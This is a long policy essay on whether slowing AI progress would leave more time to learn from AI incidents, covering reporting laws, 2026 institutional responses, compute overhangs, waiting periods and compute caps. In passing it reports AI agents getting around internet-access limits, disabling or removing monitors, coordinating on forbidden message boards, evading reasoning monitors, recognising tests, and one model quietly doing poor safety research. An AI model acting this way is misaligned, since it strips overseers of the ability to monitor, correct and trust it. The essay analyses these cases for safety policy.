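A change made in time can still fail at the next capability level. In July OpenAI learned that agents would get around limits on internet access, and in September another model did so. OpenAI caught the second case much faster, so its lessons about monitoring had carried over better than those about containment.

In both of the October cases, agents then switched off or removed monitors, which were OpenAI's main new safeguard, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The monitors also failed to flag Astra's poor work on safety research, because in most sessions its written reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and concludes that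 such monitoring will soon be of little use where it matters most.

That prediction may be too pessimistic, since he accepts that monitors which see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. But it points to a limit of all these response lags, which measure only the time to a first change. A first change, such as stopping a test, is much easier than finding out why agents behave as they do. If learning from an incident requires that explanation, OpenAI may not have finished learning from any of its incidents before the next model arrived.

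### Would reporting rules have helped?

Several governments now require developers to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, a code of practice explains how developers can meet the reporting duty in the AI Act.

| Rule | Deadline | Deadline runs from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident |
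| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has happened |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | When the developer becomes aware of it |

The EU deadlines come from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

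The reporting deadlines in all three rules start too late to shorten the longest delays. Most of the delay came before the incidents were discovered, and none of the rules sets a time limit for discovery. Even if Anthropic had reported its January break-in within an hour of noticing it in August, seven months would have passed. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after working it out, sooner than any of the three rules would normally require.

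The first message board is the incident where a reporting deadline could most plausibly have mattered. OpenAI staff noticed it around 26 May. With a 15-day limit, an official would have received a report by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Writing the report might also have forced the company to tell its incident leaders about the board, whose significance they still did not know in July.

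But the board probably fell outside the rules. California's rules cover deaths and injuries caused by stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents swapping notes in a software store had injured nobody. The Next Web makes the same point about the German wiki, which doesn't fit cleanly into any of the European categories. Minor incidents like these make the best warnings because they come early and do little harm, but a law that defines incidents by harm will tend to leave them out.

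OpenAI has partly filled this gap voluntarily. When the wiki story broke, it conceded that developers had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a security breach (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement). On 16 September it published its own standard, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. It disclosed the two October monitoring cases after 17 and 14 days, which is roughly what California would require for a far more serious incident.

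Voluntary reports depend on what a company chooses to include. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the safety of its testing, and Inc. Russia reports that the complaint cites at least 80 incidents, compared with the 19 on OpenAI's page a month earlier. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, but the public had heard little about most of the intrusions in the complaint. Compulsory reporting wouldn't necessarily fix that, because reports under the European code go to officials and not to the public, so a rival developer with the same fault might never hear of the incident.

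OpenAI is also still finding out what its agents did. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company has warned more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity and expects to spend months searching about 50 petabytes of records. If it finds an incident from last spring that the law covers, the reporting deadline will start on the day of discovery.

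## Does a slower pace weaken the pressure to adapt?

One argument is that a slowdown would leave institutions unprepared, because institutions change mainly after shocks and a slowdown brings fewer or milder ones. Governments and companies would stay much as they were, and when AI started improving quickly again, they would have to manage stronger systems using rules and habits meant for weaker ones. An overhang, the unused computing power or methods that build up during a pause, would make this worse, because capability would jump just when institutions were least ready.

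### Who makes this argument?

The argument is mostly a reconstruction, because its steps come from different people. The first step is a common view in political science. Thomas Birkland, who studied how governments respond to earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, called such shocks "focusing events". They are sudden and rare, they cause harm or suggest that greater harm could follow, and officials and the public learn of them at the same time. Wildavsky's defence of trial and error depends on a stronger version of this step.

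The second step follows from the formula for N whenever a slowdown reduces exposure by more than it lengthens each level. Gans's finding that faster adoption can reveal harms sooner also supports this step. The third step resembles one of the objections AI Impacts collected, the suspicion that faster work now may make later progress smoother.

Bostrom gives nearly the whole argument in *Superintelligence*, though he doesn't endorse it. He finds in Eric Drexler's writing on molecular nanotechnology a case for pressing ahead with a dangerous technology. On this view, the risks are great, so people need a long period of serious preparation. They will start preparing only when much of society takes the technology seriously, and that will happen only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early has less to build on, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more time to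 prepare. Research should therefore begin at once.

Even if that whole argument is true, it supports starting early rather than going fast. It also loses its force once society takes AI seriously, and developers no longer have to build something alarming to get the public's attention. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the American midterm elections in November, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

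Some philosophers have made a similar argument about safety measures in general. If an AI system is certain to fail eventually, and the damage grows with its power, then measures that postpone the failure make it worse. A slowdown that only postponed accidents would also make them worse. But this conclusion depends on failure being certain, and the main reason for slowing down is to make failure less likely.

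Opponents of a pause usually object for reasons that don't depend on how many accidents happen. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, expects any pause to come from a coalition worried about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, in which people worried about catastrophe would have little say over the details. He thinks the United States would probably halt development at home before it had a treaty, and that computing power and talent would then regroup abroad. He also likes the present arrangement partly because limited hardware slows progress enough for people to deal with risks in stages, which is an argument for a moderate pace rather than a fast one.

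### Pressure and time

Political pressure probably depends on how close together the incidents are. Suppose a legislature acts only after three serious incidents in one calendar year, because voters lose interest by the next. At the fast pace, each capability level lasts one year and brings four such incidents on average. A slowdown stretches each level to three years and reduces the number of incidents per year.

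| Pace | Incidents a year | Incidents per level | Chance of three or more in a given year | Chance of at least one such year during the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 4 | 76% | 76% |
| Slow | 2 | 6 | 32% | 69% |
| Slow, with much less use | 1 | 3 | 8% | 22% |

In the middle row, engineers have more incidents to study than at the fast pace, but the legislature is less likely to act. So the pressure argument can be right even when a slowdown increases the number of warnings per level.

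But if this law takes two years to pass and come into force, AI at the fast pace will have gone through two further levels by then. So although the fast pace makes a law more likely at each level, the law always arrives too late for the next one. At the slow pace with two incidents a year, there is a 32% chance that the first year is bad enough to produce a law by the time the next level arrives.

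Bostrom gives an example in which institutions need time more than intelligence. He imagines a new weapon that would give any later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity. It would then be better for technology to advance slowly, so that countries had longer to learn to avoid war, whether through gradual civilising influences or the shock of smaller wars. Some shocks that change institutions happen regardless of how fast the dangerous technology improves, so a slowdown leaves time for more of them. He doubts that experience would help as much with controlling superintelligence, which he thinks mainly requires foresight and theory.

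### When change is too gradual to notice

Another version of the argument is that people don't notice slow change. AI becomes a little more capable each year, and each step looks safe because the last one was. People come to depend on it, and anyone who warns of danger sounds alarmist. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point, saying that small early failures have made researchers less prone to worry.

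However, frequent small releases can hide fast progress just as well, because casual news readers will struggle to tell a large advance from a small one. People also get used to accidents faster when they hear about them more often. If faster progress doubles the number of minor incidents a year, the public's reaction may weaken sooner. So this version of the argument also counts against rapid progress in small steps.

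### A warning is an interpretation

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and threatened the people it was talking to. Many users found this funny because it could not carry out its threats. Microsoft adjusted the system.

The independent writer Gwern uses the episode in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* to argue that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot are saying that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. A failed attempt by a weak system looks clumsy or even endearing, like a small child threatening to kill someone. Adults can laugh because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has the same reason to expect this of AI.

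Gwern adds that people can read a near miss as a lucky escape that calls for more care, or as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. When they have an incentive to carry on, they tend to choose the second reading. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance, and it explains why investigators of major accidents so often find a series of earlier signs that people had ignored.

If this is right, N counts only possible warnings. But Gwern goes further and says there will be no warning shots, which seems too strong after 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons to slow down. Amodei admitted that an incident that hurt nobody was easy to dismiss. But he feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet through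 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had written about losing control of AI before, so he already had a way to interpret the attack.

### Shocks need someone ready to use them

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that accidents help only when someone has already prepared the public to understand them. She imagines AI systems in charge of intensive-care machines killing several thousand patients because they judge that this would reduce suffering and cost. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public has lost interest, and some people prefer to debate end-of-life care.

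Elmore thinks a shock works when people already believed that such an event would show AI was dangerous, quickly recognise that it has happened, and know what to do next. Her own example is ChatGPT. She had studied the debate over whether computers could ever use language like people, so seeing one do it persuaded her that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime. She left her job in another field and set up her organisation a few months later.

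The release of ChatGPT was a surprising advance rather than a warning incident, since nothing had gone wrong. Slower progress would probably bring fewer such surprises each year, even if it brought more incidents at each capability level. This may be a better reason than the number of accidents to think a slowdown would reduce the pressure on institutions to adapt.

The history of American drug law supports Elmore's point about preparation. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. About eight months later, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but it had been debating a bill to replace the old drug law since 1933. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill had stalled when Americans learned in 1962 that the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects,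 mostly in other countries. The scandal got the bill passed within months. The law required proof that drugs worked, although thalidomide's main problem was that it was dangerous.

In both cases the shock helped a bill to pass, but people had done much of the preparation beforehand. A slowdown gives people more time to prepare, so each shock could have more effect even if there were fewer of them. Elmore has an interest in this conclusion, since her organisation works to prepare the public. The drug laws suggest that a draft bill and a few determined legislators may matter more than a well-informed public.

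### Should anyone hope for a disaster?

Elmore thinks it is callous to hope for accidents that might make campaigning easier, especially in a movement that exists to prevent them. She also thinks this hope distracts people from the slow work of persuasion. One can accept that accidents lead to reform without wanting more of them.

Bostrom examines the idea that people should welcome small and medium-sized catastrophes because these would prompt precautions against a larger one, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. He calls this a "second-guessing" argument, in which someone assumes that other people are irrational and tries to use their biases to get a better response than honest persuasion would.

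He has practical and moral doubts about such arguments. Other people will ignore, misunderstand or distort a message for their own purposes, so its long-term effects are very hard to predict. He accepts that the short-term effects may be predictable enough to act on. But if everyone is trying to outwit everyone else, people can no longer trust what others say or easily find out what they really think.

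A shock can also push governments to speed up instead of becoming more cautious. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the US Congress voted within a year to spend heavily on education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. If people blamed an AI accident on a rival country, their government might well speed up AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that on the day Amodei's essay appeared, influential people in Silicon Valley objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up.

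### What institutions did in 2026

Several laws predate the attack on Hugging Face: the European Union's AI Act (2024), California's SB 53 (2025) and Illinois's SB 315. The table shows what followed OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026 that its agents were involved.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 |
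| By 25 July | OpenAI stops all use and training of the model that drove the attack | 4 |
| August | OpenAI stops internal work with Astra that doesn't meet stricter security requirements | 11 to 41 |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress, and leaders of three rival developers agree | 53 |
| By 14 September | Senators are negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models | 55 |
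| September | California adopts further AI laws | 42 to 71 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses most training and testing after another incident | 66 |
| 29 September | Six technology companies and President Trump sign a voluntary accord | 70 |
| 4 December | Congress has still passed no law on frontier AI | 136 |

OpenAI changed its practices within days because it needed nobody's permission, while the federal government took ten weeks to reach a non-binding agreement. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says the agreement relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

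In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside companies and let a federal body limit how fast capabilities grow, so here an argument for adapting to AI has led to a proposal for slowing it.

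Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. If it doubled every eight months instead, it would grow about fivefold. Even if rapid progress helps such a law pass, by the time the law takes effect it will apply to systems very different from those its drafters had in mind.

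### Did the attack cause these responses?

The laws that predate the July incident show that governments can act without one like it, though those governments may have been reacting to earlier surprises. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, for example, but legislators added rules for general-purpose models later, and ChatGPT's arrival made those rules more urgent.

Some of the later responses also had earlier origins. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, another of the three bills, grew out of a June draft. That draft would have overridden state AI rules for three years, but by late November its Democratic sponsor wanted to keep state laws that offered more protection. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would expand the reporting of safety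 incidents. The attack may therefore have changed the contents of a bill that was already being drafted.

The AI Kill Switch Act seems a clearer case, because its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But an incident counts under the bill only if it happens outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The July attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill apparently would not have covered it. The sponsors had probably already written much of the text and saw an opportunity to introduce it. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in committee in late November.

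Amodei's essay is the best evidence of a direct effect, because he says the attack helped change his mind. His other reason was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He might have called for slower progress for that reason alone. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for people to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. This somewhat supports the pressure argument, since a long pause then would have postponed the incident that helped persuade him. But he runs a company that would have had to pause, and his reasoning applies only to slowing down too early.

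Berkowitz notes that the developers faced other pressures too, since data centres were unpopular and the midterms were 51 days away when the developers' leaders endorsed a slower pace. Endorsing it, Berkowitz adds, may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so it can't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those worried about disobedient agents. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. A slowdown that reduced construction would ease the pressure over data centres even if the number of AI incidents stayed the same.

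Associated Press reports that urgency in Congress grew again in early December, after hearings about an affair between the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese spy. No AI system had failed, but people who already wanted regulation could use the scandal as evidence that technology executives can't police themselves. This suggests that campaigners don't always need an AI accident to make their case.

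A voluntary slowdown might also weaken the pressure to adapt, because legislators may see less need for a law if developers appear to be acting responsibly. That doesn't seem to have happened by December. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the Senate draft would override state laws, but none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state laws. However, Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress in the meantime, which could have outweighed any reassurance.

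It is too early to conclude that the shocks of 2026 failed to produce federal legislation, since the 1938 drug law took longer than 136 days. Institutions may also have become better prepared in less visible ways. In November, more than two dozen House members formed a group to advance AI bills. Lau and colleagues report that the group also plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

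### When incidents cause slowdowns

OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's essay followed incidents, so incidents and the pace of AI can affect each other. Simply comparing the number of incidents in fast and slow periods is therefore misleading.

Suppose incidents happen at random, four a month on average, and a company pauses for a month after any month with eight or more. If the pauses have no effect, the months before them will average about 8.7 incidents and the pauses about four. The pauses will still seem to have halved the number of incidents, because a more ordinary month tends to follow an unusually bad one.

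Late disclosure can make a slowdown seem to have had more incidents than it did. OpenAI took months to disclose many of its incidents from May and June, so if researchers count by disclosure date, they will count some of these in the autumn, when OpenAI had paused much of its work. Counting by incident date avoids this, but misses any autumn incidents that nobody has found yet.

Fast progress can also lead to both incidents and slowdowns. It gives testers less time to update their precautions, and it worries people like Amodei even before anything goes wrong. So if incidents and calls for restraint came in quick succession, we would learn little about how either affected the other.

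Incidents may even set off a cycle in which developers slow down, fewer incidents follow, and developers speed up again as concern fades. The pressure argument would then apply to the slowdown itself, because the more incidents it prevented, the harder it would be to sustain. OpenAI paused most training in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but this isn't good evidence of such a cycle, because the company had said it would resume training once it had better safeguards.

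A fairer test would use slowdowns that began for reasons unrelated to recent incidents, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. Researchers could then compare the number of incidents per amount of use at the same capability level, with and without the delay. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 fits this test better than OpenAI's pauses, since Anthropic says no incident caused it, but a single delay is not enough to separate its effect from chance.

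## Which kinds of slowdown leave the most to learn from?

By the break-even condition, a slowdown brings more warnings at a given capability level only if the extra time outweighs any fall in use, in the failure rate and in the share of failures that are noticed. Some slowdowns add months in which millions of people keep using the current models, while others add months in which a new model runs only on its developer's own computers.

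| Design | Time at the frontier | Use | Failure rate | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training, keep current models in use | Longer at the current level | Keeps growing | Falls as developers repair known faults | Rises if staff search old records |
| Hold back general release | Unchanged inside the company, though the public waits longer | Only staff use the new model | Falls if staff add safeguards | Falls unless the company reports incidents |
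| Limited release | Unchanged | Small | Falls if staff add safeguards | High if the developer monitors every user |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Slightly longer at each level | Less research use at first, but testing continues | Falls if tests find faults | Rises if outsiders take part |
| Cap on research computing | Longer at each level | Can grow if chips move to customers | Uncertain, since safety research may lose chips too | Little change |
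| Full pause | Much longer at the current level, perhaps shorter afterwards | Grows, unless the pause covers current models too | Falls as developers repair known faults | Rises if staff search old records |

Delaying training passes the break-even test most easily, because it increases both time and use at each capability level. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today.

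One proposal for a slowdown would deliberately encourage wider use of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, and mostly recommend preparing to do so.

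Holding back general release helps much less. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count it as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. Holding back release could also leave governments and independent researchers further behind in learning what the models can do. Inc. Russia reports that AISI wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November, warning that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them.

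A pause can also cover too much. In September OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. Most of the year's warnings about disobedient agents came from training and tests, so a pause like this shuts off their main source. OpenAI's pause may still have been the right response to an agent that had just got past its restrictions, and staff could study the failures they had already recorded.

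More months of testing don't always reveal more. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. A model is probably less likely to think it is being tested when it does real work, which is another reason to keep current models in ordinary use during a delay.

### When is extra time worth most?

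Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI: Foundations* argues that time is worth more when models are more capable. Amodei applies the same idea to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Models then could barely act in the world and weren't capable of much deception, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

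Time gained at the last capability levels may also be worth more because those levels could go by very quickly. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If AI speeds up research that much, each level will last less time than the one before.

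Suppose that each capability level lasts four months now but only one month later on, that people see an average of one incident every two months, as in the invented case, and that a fix takes six weeks. Adding two months to a four-month level raises the chance of a warning in time to act from 71% to 89%. Adding two months to a one-month level raises that chance from zero to 53%, because without the extra time the level ends before any fix is ready.

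One argument for stopping earlier is that stopping late is hard, because a developer that waits for the most instructive moment has to recognise it while AI moves through capability levels faster and faster. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. If he is even roughly right, little of the valuable late period remains.

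Some of the necessary work also takes the same amount of time however capable the models are. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious and then to negotiate an international deal. Diplomats don't need a more capable model to begin talks. A month of work on a treaty is worth as much now as later, and there may not be time for it later.

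Amodei's argument about 2023 doesn't count against stopping now, since by his own account researchers can still learn plenty from current models. OpenAI alone has about 50 petabytes of records still to search. Amodei still rejects a pause, because he thinks it is infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He and Lifland also disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress.

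### How a pause can end in a jump

A pause on training doesn't by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. When the pause ends, a developer can use the new chips and methods together in its next model. That model may be several capability levels above the last one. Nobody will have used models at the levels in between, so those levels will have produced no warnings, just as utilities got none from the intermediate sizes of nuclear reactor they skipped in the 1960s.

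The size of the jump depends on how fast these advantages build up. In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a model of AI research, computing power grows by about 180% a year, or a factor of 2.8. Carlsmith estimates that the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, which gives another factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these double a developer's effective computing power about every four months.

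Suppose each doubling of effective computing power brings one new capability level. Over a two-year pause, effective computing power would grow about 63-fold, or about six doublings. If developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, they would jump to the sixth level above the current one, reaching it on the same date as if nobody had paused. The time they would have spent at the five levels in between would instead be spent at the current level.

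The next table continues this example with half an incident seen per month. It shows how many of the first six levels, including the current one, would produce an average of at least one warning.

| What happens | Levels skipped | Levels that give a warning, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | None | 5.2 |
| Two-year pause, then full speed | 5 | 1.0 |
| The same, but with no new chips during the pause | 2 | 3.6 |
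| Two-year pause, then one new level every four months | None | 5.3 |

The last two rows show the usual replies to the overhang objection. If a restraint covers hardware as well as training, only better methods can build up while it lasts. If a regulator lifts the restraint gradually, developers still have to pass through every level, and they still get two extra years at the current one.

Both replies have drawbacks. Companies run models for customers on many of the same kinds of chips they use for training, so a freeze on new chips would also limit how much people could use current models. A gradual exit needs a regulator strong enough to hold developers back for years after the pause ends, when they have strong reasons to hurry.

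The jump would also be smaller than the second row implies. Training a large model takes months, and researchers have to try methods at large scale to find out which ones still work there. Investors might buy fewer chips if they didn't expect a better model to earn back what they spent. A pause that covered research as well as training would also slow the improvement in methods. An overhang that led developers to skip two or three levels seems more plausible than one that led them to skip five, though it would still remove the warnings closest to the danger.

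### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of the first kind in the table of designs. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the start moved from November to January, and that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by then.

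Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated with its model of AI progress that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and will have better methods to use when pretraining starts, creating a small overhang.

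A six-week delay can still help people learn, because it gives them more time with the models Anthropic already sells. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, notes that the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers had new models to try. But rivals didn't stop, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The delay may therefore have added very little time at the capability level of the industry's frontier.

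Anthropic's customers, its staff and the outside evaluators it has begun to admit could notice failures during the delay. Outsiders can't easily check the delay itself. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in October of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

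### The waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow over time.

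A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because the company's researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Leaving the new model unused for that long sets progress back about five and a half days if it would make research 10% faster, and 30 days if it would double the speed. These delays accumulate, because when one model arrives late, researchers also start using it late to develop the next.

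Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total delay with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. In the simulations, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not add the extra year or two he hopes for. The 60-day wait produced about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, and at that ratio a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

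Lifland used his group's own model to estimate the effect on earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, he assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A company that could avoid the rule by making many modest upgrades would lose less time.

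The model's assumptions about AI researchers matter even more. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI gets better more slowly at judging whether a measured improvement has real value, a skill that is hard to train because the judgement is hard to check. When this skill improved a sixth as fast, AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work arrived in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month shift is almost five times Gould and Bostock's 126 days. A company in this slower world would train more models before reaching superintelligence and so wait more times, but each wait would set it back less, so the total effect is hard to guess.

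Even a 126-day delay adds few warnings if it is spread over several levels. With six levels to go, each would last three weeks longer. In the invented case, that would raise the chance of a warning at a level that would otherwise last four months from 86% to 90%. The stronger argument for waiting is that testers can find a fault before the model passes it on. OpenAI trained one of its models while agents were using a forbidden message board, and that model's agents later set up another.

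Two weeks may not be long enough to find and repair such a fault. OpenAI's staff noticed the first message board about 14 days after the first note appeared, so a 14-day wait would have ended about then. Of the six incidents of 2026 with fairly precise dates, two led to a first change within 14 days, three within 60 and four within 90. Testers might work faster if they knew they had a deadline, though a failure late in the wait would leave them less time.

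Anthropic's version exempts safety, security and alignment research, so its staff would still see the new model at work. That could be valuable, since OpenAI caught Astra doing poor work on this kind of task. But Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety. A method for making models follow instructions better, for instance, could count as either safety or capability work.

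annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a version that outsiders could check more easily. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact set of weights, and the clock would start that day. Until the wait was over, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that involve swarms of agents or very long tasks, take longer to show.

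The developer could keep training further versions in the meantime under this design. annawang didn't include a ban on training, partly because it would create an overhang of better methods and partly because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could also let a developer use one version early in an emergency, for example to repair a model that was already causing harm.

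Amodei's proposed law would do more to raise the share of incidents seen than Anthropic's 14 days do. It would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, give evaluators access much like an employee's, and publicly disclose serious incidents. A company could do all of this without waiting. If the law raised the share of incidents seen from half to nearly all, it would add more warnings than three extra weeks at each capability level.

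### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers stay below each of its capability thresholds until they have shown that their safeguards are sufficient, with no fixed length for the delay. The essay also proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, on the grounds that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it.

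OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a measure of a model's IQ.

The first threshold would test whether people can still monitor the models, which makes sense for anyone who wants to learn from incidents. If monitors stop working, people see a smaller share of incidents and learn much less from extra time at a capability level. But perplexity is a poor way to mark the capability levels that matter here. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.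 A model could therefore become able to fail in new ways without reaching the next threshold.

OpenAI published its own perplexity scores over time, but it produced them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The essay also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. Without an outside judge, the people who observed the safeguards in use would also be the ones who wanted to move on.

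Amodei also wants governments to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland thinks officials would have to make contested judgements, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. He still wants governments to have this power, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But to set the pace of AI development, he prefers a limit on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

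### Compute caps and the longer slowdown

A cap on computing avoids arguments over whether a safeguard is good enough, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety case. Its effect depends on whether it cuts computing once or stops it from growing. In the overhang example, effective computing power doubles every four months, so a company that gave up half its research chips would face a one-time delay of about four months. If computing stopped growing but methods improved as before, each capability level would last eight months instead of four.

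That would use the time better than a single pause of the same total length, because each new level would get some of it. Since an incident can happen on any day of a level, the response lags of 2026 suggest that developers would make a first change before the next level in about four cases out of six if levels lasted eight months, and in about three out of six if they lasted four months. The cap could also free chips for customers, which would increase use of models at the current level. But developers also need computing power to study failures, so a cap that didn't exempt safety research could lengthen the response lag.

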